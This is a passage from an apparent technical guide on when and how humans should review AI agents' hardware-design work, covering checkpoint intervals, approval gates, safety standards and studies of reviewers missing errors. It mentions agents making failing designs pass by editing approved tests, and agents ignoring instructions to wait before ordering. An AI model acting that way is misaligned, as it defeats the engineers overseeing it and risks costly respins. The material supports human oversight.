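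The supercomputing literature also covers a case closer to human review, in which a fault corrupts the data while the program keeps running and only a later verification reveals it. The program then has to return to its last verified save and loses the whole interval, whereas a crash, which is obvious at once, loses half of it on average. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best interval for such faults is √(μ(V + C)), where *V* is the time the verification takes.

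An agent's errors also stay hidden until someone checks the work. If the reviewer can find the step where an error began, the agent keeps the sound steps before it and the basic rule applies. If the reviewer can tell only that the result is wrong, the agent must go back to the last approved version, and the best interval in the example falls from 22 steps to 16. A clear record of each change lets a team review less often because it helps the reviewer find where the error began.

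A team can also move a review to a convenient moment, such as the completion of a block. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues consider a program that fails every eight hours on average and can save only at 20-minute intervals. If it saves 20 minutes too early, it is still 99% as efficient as one that saves at the best time.

The paper also covers programs that keep computing while they save. A program that can run at half speed during a save should save more often, because each save delays it only half as long. Similarly, if the agent can work on another block while an engineer reviews the first one, each review delays the project less, so the team can review more often.

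### An experiment with human reviewers

Zhou, Roy and colleagues tested a more detailed version of this calculation on people in *When Should Users Check?* (2026). They first watched eight participants supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including planning a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. On four of the tasks, participants checked only the finished result, and seven of the eight participants were dissatisfied with this.

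Most participants handled errors using what the researchers call the confirmation–diagnosis–correction–redo pattern. They compared the final result with the one they wanted. If it was wrong, they read the agent's record from the start until they found the first bad step. They then told the agent how to correct that step, and the agent repeated the work from there. Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of 40 runs and correction in 33. In five runs, they failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants had expected the agent to recover by itself.

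The model assigns a time to each stage of this pattern. Suppose the user has approved everything up to step *i* and the next checkpoint is at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then the sum of

- the time to confirm step *j*;
- the chance that everything up to *j* is correct, times the expected time to finish from *j*;
- for each step *m* where the first error might be, the chance that it is there, times the time to diagnose and correct it, redo steps *m* to *j* and finish from the last sound step.

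A dynamic programming algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every earlier step. Unlike the basic rule, the model includes the time spent on diagnosis, allows redone steps to fail again and can use a different error rate for each step. The time needed to explain a correction doesn't affect the schedule, because somebody has to correct the error no matter when it is found.

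The model makes four main assumptions: results are clearly right or wrong, users have to read from the last approved step because they do not know the task well, errors carry forward, and approved steps are correct. The first is doubtful in hardware because an arrangement of components can be mediocre without being wrong, and the last is doubtful because an engineer can approve a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues then recruited 48 people from a university community and gave them simulated agents with fixed speeds and errors. The tasks were filling an online shopping cart in 8 steps, editing an image in 12 and playing Overcooked in 16. Participants did each kind of task twice with different content, once with a single check at the end and once with the model's checkpoints. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Time fell by 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked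 and 7% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred the single check at the end.

Most of the saving came from early errors. The checkpoints cut the total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong near the start and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but they added 4.5% when it went wrong near the end. This fits the basic rule, since an early error has the most time to spread. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because they had to consider only the latest steps.

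The 13.54% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, even on these tasks. Every run in the comparison contained an error. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and in those runs the extra checks would only have added time. The researchers also tested only one alternative with people, a single check at the end. In their simulations, schedules that placed a similar number of checks at random took only slightly longer than the model's schedule, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their positions.

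The results are also a poor guide to chip design. The tasks were office and everyday ones that took about four minutes, and the agents got between 7% and 12.5% of their steps wrong. The researchers took those error rates from their own trial runs and noted that they fit benchmark results for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Newer models have since replaced those, so the rates are probably out of date. When the researchers simulated a 16-step image-editing task with an agent that was right 99% of the time, their model of when to check kept only the final check. A hardware team can use the same method, but it needs its own error rates and times.

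### Whether to review before a fabrication order

The interval rule accounts only for redoing the agent's steps, so it does not work for a gate, where a missed error can also mean a respin. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends focusing human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and notes that a checkpoint after such a change is too late. Zhou and colleagues, whose model counts only time, likewise suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

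At a gate, the team has to decide whether a review is worth its cost. It is if

chance of a remaining error × chance that the review finds it × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose two engineers would each spend a day reviewing a design, which would cost $1,600 at $100 an hour. They estimate a 20% chance that the design still contains an error that would force a respin, and a 50% chance that they would find it. If the design is a board and a respin costs $30,000, the review saves 0.2 × 0.5 × $30,000 = $3,000 on average, so it is worth doing. If the design is a chip and a respin costs $10 million, the review saves $1 million on average, enough to pay for 10,000 hours of engineering time.

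The same review is worthwhile for the board only if the chance of a remaining error is above about 11%, and for the chip only if it is above about one in 3,000. Most chip projects in Siemens EDA's surveys did not achieve first-silicon success, so hardly any chip team could justify enough confidence in its design to skip such a review.

A second review of the same kind would have less to find. If it also had a 50% chance of finding an error that the first one missed, it would save $1,500 on the board, slightly less than the review costs. On the chip it would still save $500,000. In practice it would probably save less, because the second pair of engineers may miss the same errors as the first.

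The loss avoided is easy to overestimate. A respin costs the same however many errors it fixes, so finding one error saves little if another forces a respin anyway. If two errors remain that would each force a respin, and the engineers have an independent 50% chance of finding each, they avoid the respin only 25% of the time. The loss is also smaller if the team has already budgeted for a second version. The cost of the review should include any delay, because a week's delay to an important chip may cost much more than the engineers' pay.

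Factories have long used a simpler version of the gate inequality, which assumes that inspection always finds the fault. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed an all-or-none rule for inspecting incoming parts in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. Let *k₁* be the cost of inspecting one part and *k₂* the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad part. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains that a company should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above k₁/k₂, and none if it is below.

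In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a set with a bad one cost $30. Testing would have been worthwhile if more than 1% of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. Testing them all wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or nearly $18 per 60-circuit television. In another example, checking a department-store transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking was worthwhile if more than one transaction in 2,000 was wrong. One in 1,000 was, so the store should have checked every transaction.

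Deming's rule requires a stable error rate, and SPC for Excel notes that a company that stops inspecting must still sample enough parts to know the rate has not changed. An agent's error rate may change when the team installs a new model or starts a different kind of block. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, applied the rule to several manufacturing cases, including inspections between the steps of a process. Deming aimed to improve each process until full inspection was no longer necessary, but in several of these cases it remained necessary indefinitely.

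The cost of letting a bad part through can also be hard to estimate. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) argues that most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The cost is easier to estimate when a board fails on the engineer's bench than when it fails after customers have bought it, because the team can get a quotation for the respin.

### Even and uneven spacing

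Deming's answer is to inspect every part or none, because one bad part does not spoil the next. Each inspection saves the same amount on average, so if one is worthwhile, they all are. But an agent's error spreads from step to step, and one review can stop the damage from errors at any earlier step. The best schedule for an agent is therefore usually somewhere between reviewing every step and reviewing none.

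When a production line has several stages, someone must also decide where to inspect. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) considered both where to inspect and how much to inspect at each location. They showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an extreme point, where the amounts of inspection are at the limits of what is possible. This leaves far fewer plans to compare, and they used dynamic programming to find the cheapest, as Zhou and colleagues later did for agents.

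Such models assume that a fault remains visible until somebody inspects for it. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, examines what happens when evidence of the fault fades. If a product fails its final test, the manufacturer wants to know which stage caused the failure, but each later stage makes the products from good and bad earlier stages look more alike. The number of stages over which a manufacturer can still trace a fault from the final results is about

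H ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

In this formula, *n* is the number of finished products tested, *Δ²* measures how much a good and a bad result differ just after the stage in question, and *η* is the largest share of that difference that survives each further stage. Emadi's example is a 50-stage chip-making process with 10,000 test wafers and a *Δ²* of 0.2. If *η* is 0.85, the limit is about 47 stages, so the process needs at least one inspection before the final test. If *η* is 0.90, the limit is 72 stages, so the final test is enough.

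Emadi proves that spacing checkpoints evenly is best for the worst case if evidence fades at the same rate at every step. The hardest error to trace is the one at the start of the longest gap, and even spacing makes that gap as short as possible. With four checkpoints in 50 steps, for example, no gap has to be longer than ten. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checkpoints, even spacing gave a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than schedules with early, late or random checkpoints.

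Checkpoints should be closer together where evidence is lost faster. For example, an agent that restructures a whole pipeline probably makes earlier errors harder to trace than one that adjusts a single constant. Emadi's method limits how much evidence can be lost between checkpoints and places each one as late as that limit allows.

These results are about tracing errors to their source, not minimising the cost of reviewing and redoing work. They also rely on comparing many finished products, while a chip project usually has one design. They are more useful to a company that runs the same agent on hundreds of similar blocks and wants to know where the agent tends to make mistakes.

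Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, do include the effort of reviewing. They fix the number of reviews and work out when each should happen, assuming that the agent drifts further from what the person wants as it works alone. If reviews take almost no effort, the gaps before each one should be nearly equal. If later reviews take more effort because the reviewer has a longer draft to read, the gaps should stay the same or grow, so that more reviews come early. If the effort rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very first steps.

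They tested several schedules with three reviews in ten steps, on two kinds of task. In the first, an agent built ten web pages. Reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6 led to an average quality score of 7.74 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for steps 2, 5 and 8, and 6.58 for steps 7, 8 and 9. Pages built without review scored 4.36. The difference between the top two schedules is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, but the earlier schedule required a third less review effort. In the second, an agent wrote literature reviews for 40 research papers, and the schedules differed by at most 0.2 points. Language models acted as both the human reviewer and the judge, so the results are weak evidence of how engineers would perform.

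How a hardware team should space its reviews therefore depends partly on what the reviewer reads. If an engineer reads only the changes since the last checkpoint, later reviews take no more work than earlier ones, and roughly even spacing is reasonable. If the engineer rereads the whole schematic every time, the reviews should be closer together at the start.

Error rates can also vary between steps. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task in which the agent was right only 75% of the time on four steps in the middle and at least 90% of the time elsewhere. Their model placed more checkpoints around the four weak steps. Similarly, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues say that when a supercomputer fails most often at the beginning of a run, the time between saves should lengthen as the run continues. An agent may also make more of its serious errors early, while it is working out what the specification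 means.

### Unknown error rates and imperfect reviewers

All these calculations need an error rate. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, another classic inspection model, assumes that defects occur independently and that the manufacturer knows their rate. A team with a new agent does not know its error rate, but will eventually be able to estimate it from records of past reviews.

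Because the interval rule uses a square root, a moderate mistake in estimating the error rate adds little overhead. If a team assumes an error rate of 1% and the true rate is 4%, it will review every 22 steps when it should review about every 13, but its overhead will be only 8% higher than necessary. A very bad guess adds much more. If the true rate is 0.01%, reviewing every 22 steps creates about five times as much overhead as the best interval would.

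A team can also adjust the interval without knowing the error rate, because reviewing and redoing work take about the same amount of time at the best interval. In the example, the engineer spends 15 minutes on each review and the agent spends an average of 14 minutes redoing work. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the time between saves to keep the time spent saving equal to the time spent redoing lost work. A team that has spent ten hours on reviews and two on redoing work could lengthen its interval if its reviewers are finding the errors. If the reviewers are missing most of the errors, the agent will redo little work and the interval will look too short when it is actually too long.

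Reviewers do miss errors. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants overlooked small but consequential mistakes in an agent's record. Let *d* be the chance that a review finds an existing error. An error that slips through spoils at least one more full interval, and for small *pk* the best interval becomes

k ≈ √(2c / (pr)) × √(d / (2 − d))

If reviewers find 70% of errors, the interval in the example falls from 22 steps to 16. If they find half, it falls to 13. But this formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the error. If no reviewer can see the error, reviewing more often takes more time without finding it.

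Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that when verifications are imperfect, spacing them evenly is no longer best. The best combination of verifications is also too hard to compute for large problems, but favouring those with the highest accuracy for the resources they use works well in practice.

The assumption of a clean redo can also fail. An agent that mistypes a signal name will probably get it right the second time, but one that has misread the requirement for a full buffer will probably repeat the mistake until somebody corrects its interpretation. In the example, the first scheduled review would come 22 steps after the misreading. An engineer who checks the interpretation before the agent builds on it can catch the mistake before it spoils any work.

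## Choosing where the project must stop for approval

An engineer needs a fixed point in the project to look for misread requirements before the agent builds on them. Some decisions before the fabrication order therefore need approval too, because automated checks rely on them without testing them.

### The gates in a chip project

Approving the specification commits the team to the requirements the agent will use for the design, the tests and any formal proofs. NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, define valid requirements as clear, complete, consistent, individually verifiable and traceable to a higher goal. Each requirement needs a number or condition that a test can check. The person responsible for the product should approve the list together with the lead architect, because the architect may not know everything customers need. Without this approval, a requirement can be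 missing and no tool will report it. This happened when Design Conductor's specification lacked a limit on clock cycles per instruction.

The architecture defines the chip's blocks, how they communicate, how much memory they have and which ready-made blocks the company will license. The evidence for it is a comparison with the alternatives and estimates of speed, power and area, each with a margin. An agent can prepare much of this evidence. The lead architect should approve the architecture together with the layout and software engineers, whose work depends on it. If nobody reviews it, every block can pass its tests even though the chip moves data too slowly, and the team may have to rewrite most of the blocks to fix the problem.

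The verification plan defines what the team will accept as evidence that the chip works. It should link every requirement to a test or formal property, state where the expected results come from and list what nobody will test. A verification engineer who did not work on the design should approve it. For aircraft electronics, the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, also calls for a review of each test to confirm that it suits its requirement. Without this approval step, the agent can build the same misreading into both the design and the testbench, as in the example of the full buffer.

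At the design freeze, the team stops changing the RTL so that it can finish the layout and run sign-off on a stable design. All planned tests should pass on a single version, and the team should have listed the known bugs and explained anything the tests did not reach. The design, verification and layout leads should approve the freeze together. Without a freeze, an agent can keep making small improvements indefinitely, and the sign-off results may not apply to the current design.

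Releasing the design to fabrication commits the company to the factory's bill and a wait of several months, and an error missed at this point can require a respin. Before release, the team needs clean results for timing, design rules and layout-versus-schematic comparison, and a formal proof that the circuit in the layout still behaves like the frozen RTL. All these results must come from the same files that go to the factory. The technical leads confirm the evidence, and a manager who controls the budget places the order. The agent should not have access to the ordering system, because it can misread or ignore an instruction to wait.

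The first power-up requires little spending, but it can cause permanent damage. A wrong supply voltage can instantly destroy the first samples, along with the evidence of what was wrong with them. The engineers need a written procedure with the expected voltages and currents, a current limit on the power supply, and one person with the authority to stop the test. The head of the laboratory should approve the procedure, especially if an agent will control the instruments.

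### The gates in a board project

A board project makes the same six commitments on a smaller scale.

| Gate | Commitment | Evidence | Who approves | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Functions, size, connectors and target cost | Measurable requirements and a drawing of the enclosure | Product owner and lead electrical engineer | The board works but does not fit its case |
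| Architecture | Main components and power supply | Power budget, datasheets and proof that the parts are available | Lead electrical engineer | The team cannot buy a key part after designing the board around it |
| Verification plan | Which errors the team will look for, and how | A list of simulations, datasheet comparisons and bench tests | An engineer who did not draw the schematic | Nobody can measure a faulty signal because the board has no test point for it |
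| Design freeze | Final schematic, layout and parts list | Pin-by-pin datasheet review and clean rule checks | A second electrical engineer | A late change of component forces a new layout |
| Release to fabrication | Payment for boards, parts and assembly | Factory files and parts list that match the approved version | Lead electrical engineer and budget holder | The team pays for a respin and waits about four weeks |
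| First power-up | Risk to the prototypes | Resistance measurements, expected voltages and a current limit | The engineer in charge of the bench | One wiring error destroys several prototypes |

Six full reviews would be too many for most boards. At the earlier rate, a review that takes two engineers a day costs $1,600, so six cost $9,600, about a third of the $30,000 respin in the same example. A board team could combine the specification and architecture gates, approve the verification plan in half an hour and keep the full-day review for the release. NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria*, the agency's guidance on software reviews, likewise gives the longest possible list and tells project teams to tailor it.

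### Where the practice comes from

NASA holds a preliminary design review before a project starts detailed design, and a critical design review before it starts full-scale fabrication. US defence programmes must hold the same two reviews unless they obtain a waiver, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guidance, *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. NASA sets entrance criteria, which a project must meet before the review begins, and success criteria, which it must meet to pass. The table gives a selection, including some for the test readiness review, which resembles the gate before first power-up.

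| NASA review | Entrance criteria | Success criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | A preliminary design that meets all technical requirements or has waivers; a verification plan | Complete, traceable requirements; acceptable risk; adequate margins for quantities such as mass, power and memory |
| Critical design review | A detailed design that meets all requirements or has waivers; a list of single points of failure and the reasons for accepting them | Interface documents mature enough for fabrication; complete verification plans; selected electronic parts |
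| Test readiness review | Approved test procedures; a named test director; a record of the exact hardware and software under test | A reasonable expectation that the test will meet its objectives; formal acceptance of the remaining risk where required |

For both design reviews, the project must also have resolved the issues from earlier reviews or have a plan to resolve them. The technical team, the project manager and the head of the review board agree on preliminary success criteria beforehand, which makes it harder to lower the standard once they have seen the design.

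Software can check many of the entrance criteria for an agent's work, such as whether every document exists and every planned test has passed. This saves reviewers from spending time on an unfinished design. The success criteria contain words such as "adequate" and "acceptable", so a person has to judge whether the design meets them.

NASA also separates the people who review a design from those who decide what to do about the findings. Under the procedure in *Critical Design Review for Unmanned Missions* (1995), the review board reports to the responsible manager, who writes a response to each finding. The authority that called the review then approves or rejects those responses. In a chip project, an agent could draft the responses, but it should not also approve them.

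These rules suit spacecraft, which are hard to repair after launch. A company that can afford a second board has less reason to follow them in full. The rules also don't show how many errors the reviews catch.

The stage-gate method brought similar reviews to commercial product development. Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, developed it in the 1980s from studies of how companies launch new products. At the gate after each stage of work, managers compare the results with agreed criteria and decide whether to continue the project, cancel it, put it on hold or send the work back. The option to cancel matters for chips too, because a design can pass every technical check and still not be worth making if a competitor has already released a better one.

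### What an approval covers

Between approval gates, an agent passes files to other tools many times, usually reporting that its own step succeeded. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines these handoffs in 115 systems that use language models to design or test electronics. It distinguishes the agent's success from acceptance, which requires the next tool or engineer to confirm that the files meet the requirements of the next stage.

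For example, an agent may simplify a circuit and report that it now takes up less area. The layout stage should still reject the circuit if a formal comparison shows that its behaviour has changed. It should also reject a correct circuit that comes with an outdated file of timing limits, because the layout tool would then optimise the layout for the wrong speed.

Liu and colleagues found that 91 of the 115 systems produce check results, but only five explicitly take a reference, such as a testbench or a trusted model, as an input. More may take one, because the counts include only what the published descriptions report. Even so, a success report from such a system often means only that the design passed checks that weren't based on an independent statement of what it should do.

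Liu and colleagues add that records of version and origin determine whether evidence applies to the delivered files. An approval therefore covers only the exact version the reviewer examined. A team can enforce this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. At the gate, the software records the tool versions and the hashes of the design, tests, timing limits and component libraries. Before the order goes out, it recalculates the hashes and blocks the order if any differ.

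A small change after approval does not have to restart the whole review. If the agent corrects one block, the team can rerun the automated checks, and the reviewer can read the change and whatever depends on it. This works only if the project records those dependencies, because a changed timing limit may look trivial in the file but can invalidate the timing results for the entire chip.

The survey also distinguishes several kinds of human involvement that teams often treat as one: clarifying a requirement, stating a preference, approving an exception and signing off the result. Any engineer on the project might answer a question about a preference, but the team should name in advance who may overrule a failed check or accept a remaining risk. Otherwise the agent may treat an engineer's informal answer as permission to proceed.

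### Stopping between gates

A triggered stop can catch a problem long before the next gate, which comes at a planned point whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Toyota made this practice famous in manufacturing. In 1924 Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company, introduced an automatic loom that stopped when a thread broke, so it would not keep weaving faulty cloth. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. If they cannot solve it before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops.

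An agent's error can spread through a design, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may not stop on its own. Separate software should therefore watch for the conditions that require approval. Five of these conditions are particularly useful in hardware projects.

When someone changes the specification, the agent should stop work on every block that depends on the changed line. An engineer then decides which finished work is still valid. The agent can continue with unrelated blocks.

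An agent can make a failing design pass by changing the test. It should be free to add tests, but if it changes an approved test, reference model or error tolerance, work should stop until a person has seen the change. The same applies if it changes the assumptions behind a check, such as when VerCore's input signals arrive.

The project should stop for approval before waiving a rule violation. Rule checks often report violations that engineers consider harmless. NASA defines a waiver as a documented authorisation that releases a project from meeting a requirement. The agent may propose a waiver and explain why, but a person should decide whether to grant it, and it should apply only to that violation in that version of the design.

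**Repeated failure.** Suppose the agent usually has a 60% chance of fixing a failed test on each attempt. It would then fail five times in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). After five failures, this problem is more likely to be different from the usual ones, perhaps because two requirements contradict each other, and an engineer may see this sooner than the agent.

The team can require approval before an agent spends more than a set amount of computing time or money. This catches an agent that keeps making changes without getting closer to its goal, even if no single test fails repeatedly. The limit could be twice what similar finished tasks used.

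Too many stops would cancel out the benefit. In the earlier example of a review every 22 steps, reviewing and redoing work took 1.3 minutes per step. If triggers stop the agent once every 50 steps and an engineer needs five minutes each time, the stops add 0.1 minutes per step. If triggers stop it every four steps, the stops add 1.25 minutes per step and nearly double the overhead. A team should record how often each trigger leads to a real correction and narrow the ones that rarely do.

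Triggers cannot replace gates, because they respond only to conditions that somebody thought of in advance. An agent may misread the requirement for what happens when a buffer is full without changing a requirement, editing a test, failing a check or exceeding its budget, so triggers based on those conditions would not catch the mistake.

### What vendors say their agents may do alone

Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys describe the division of work between agents and engineers differently. These are vendors' statements about products they want to sell.

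In *You'll Still Do the Work—You Just Won't Do the Boring Part* (2026), Cadence decides what needs approval according to risk. It says agents can do routine, easily checked work with little supervision, such as sorting test failures, preparing first setups and writing documentation. Architecture, trade-offs and anything that affects tape-out remain "gated behind your review". Cadence also describes an agent at NVIDIA that it rates Level 5 for autonomy. The agent runs the whole verification process with little human involvement, while engineers inspect and guide it "as needed". Engineers can intervene under this arrangement, but it is a gate only if the work has to wait for them.

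Siemens reserves more decisions for people. Foster, its chief scientist for verification, writes in iTnews Asia's *Agentic AI tackles RTL verification's productivity gap* that full autonomy in RTL verification is neither realistic nor desirable. In his account, agents plan limited actions, run them and summarise the results, and engineers make every decision that affects what the design should do, what the tests should cover and when verification is complete. He recommends explicit approval points and says engineers keep authority over sign-off.

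Synopsys puts the most emphasis on autonomy. In July 2026, it announced a "fully autonomous" agent that takes verification from the test plan to coverage closure, the point at which the tests have exercised a target share of the design (Synopsys, 2026). The company said the agent reaches tested RTL up to 50 times faster than traditional methods, but did not mention any point at which an engineer must approve the work. Its earlier article, *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows*, said that people "must always be in the loop" and would monitor even its most autonomous agents at predefined checkpoints. The company planned general availability for its wider set of agents at the end of 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Expands Agentic AI Across Semiconductor Design With AgentEngineer and Autopilot*.

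Siemens and Synopsys differ most clearly on the end of verification, which Siemens leaves to engineers and Synopsys includes in the agent's task. A customer could combine the two approaches by letting the agent work until it reaches the coverage target, then having an engineer decide whether that target was enough. The engineer must decide because coverage measures which parts of the design the tests exercised, and a test can exercise a circuit without checking that its output is right.

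None of the three companies claims that an agent should release a chip to the factory by itself. *Agentic AI and the Future of Chip Design* (Rajendiran, 2026) reported that no speaker at a June 2026 industry panel argued that fully autonomous tape-outs were imminent. All six speakers represented companies that sell design tools or services, so they had a commercial reason to promise more autonomy. But they also sell to engineers, who may prefer to hear that their judgment is still needed.

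### What the standards for aircraft and cars require

Most companies can choose their own approval points. Makers of safety-critical electronics must also show what would happen if a design tool made a mistake. Under their standards, the main alternative to proving that the tool is reliable is an independent check of its output.

DO-254, the aviation industry's standard for electronic hardware, assigns each function a level according to the harm that a failure could cause, with A the most severe. The FAA recognises DO-254 in its guidance as one acceptable way to comply with its regulations, though companies may propose another. For each tool it uses, a company first identifies the version and what the tool does. If an independent method fully checks the tool's output, the company does not have to qualify the tool (show that it works correctly for its intended use). The independent check has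 to cover the errors that the tool could introduce into the design or fail to detect.

Without such a check, DO-254 requires further assessment of design tools at levels A, B and C and of verification tools at levels A and B. A company can cite a tool's past use, but the FAA wants enough data to show that this history is credible and relevant to the new task. Past use alone is not enough for a design tool. Siemens (2023) reports that project teams have often cited independent assessment or past use as a reason to skip qualification, without enough evidence for either.

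If one agent writes both the RTL and the tests, it would be hard to present its tests as an independent check. The FAA also says that a tool counts as a verification tool if it generates test cases and uses coverage to decide when testing is complete. An agent like the one Synopsys announced would probably fall under this rule. The toolmaker Aldec recommends that engineers provide the independent assessment by reviewing verification results by hand wherever feasible.

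ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, classifies each use of a tool with two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could not introduce an error or leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Siemens expects many uses of chip-design software to be TI2. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 if it has medium confidence and TD3 otherwise. Together, the two ratings give a tool confidence level:

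| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

According to Synopsys' *Meeting Auto Safety Standards with EDA Tools & IP Solutions*, tools at tool confidence levels 2 and 3 (TCL2 and TCL3) need to be qualified, but tools at TCL1 do not. The recommended qualification methods depend on how dangerous a failure of the finished product would be.

Suppose an agent writes the RTL for a brake controller. The agent could introduce an error, so its impact is TI2. If engineers test the RTL against a reference model that other people wrote, and formally prove the main safety properties, the company may be able to justify TD1 and use the agent without qualifying it. If the agent wrote the only tests, TD3 is more realistic, and the company would have to qualify the agent.

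Qualifying an agent would be difficult because its behaviour can change whenever the developer updates the underlying model. DO-254 requires companies to keep tools under configuration management, according to Verification Academy's *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254*, so they have to control which version they use. The team would probably have to repeat at least part of the qualification for a new model, but could keep using the same independent tests.

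## Carrying out a review that finds errors

A reviewer's approval protects the project only if the reviewer notices errors that the automated checks missed. The earlier calculations assumed that a reviewer finds 50% or 70% of the errors in a design. In recent experiments with AI agents, people often found fewer, and those who found the errors tended to review differently from those who missed them.

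### Why people miss a machine's errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic problem in factories and aircraft cockpits. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that the machine is doing it properly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, called this "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, since the operator can then only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

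Review is difficult partly because attention fades. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise tick the boxes on a checklist without examining the work.

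Finding errors also takes skill. Operators learn how a process behaves by running it, and they lose that knowledge when they stop. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. An engineer who approves schematics for years without drawing any may likewise become worse at spotting a bad one.

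*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the attention problem in two experiments with 40 people. In four 30-minute flight simulator sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant-reliability system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures, which the researchers called complacency.

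When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review, also links complacency to having several tasks at once. An engineer who approves an agent's changes between other tasks is therefore reviewing under the conditions in which people did worst. Unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent at a checkpoint waits, so the engineer can put all other work aside during the review.

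### Approving without reading

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

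A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

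Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and an engineer would probably be more careful with a board the company is about to pay for. The decline over a session is still a good reason not to ask an engineer for dozens of small approvals a day. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently give more thought to one substantial decision than to a stream of minor ones.

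Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to an engineering review, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants corrected 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

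Nearly everyone did some checking of their own. In 23 cases it was only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In 40 cases the participant tested a risk specific to the task, and 26 of those (65%) ended in a correction, compared with two of the other 31 cases. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't.

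Knowledge of the subject also seemed to help. Beginners in Python corrected 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers corrected 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A hardware team should therefore choose a reviewer who knows power supplies or processor pipelines over one who knows only the agent.

Professionals take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced and 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky if the agent also wrote the tests.

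### Three studies of what reviewers see

A better display of the agent's work might help reviewers find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps in a log with screenshots.

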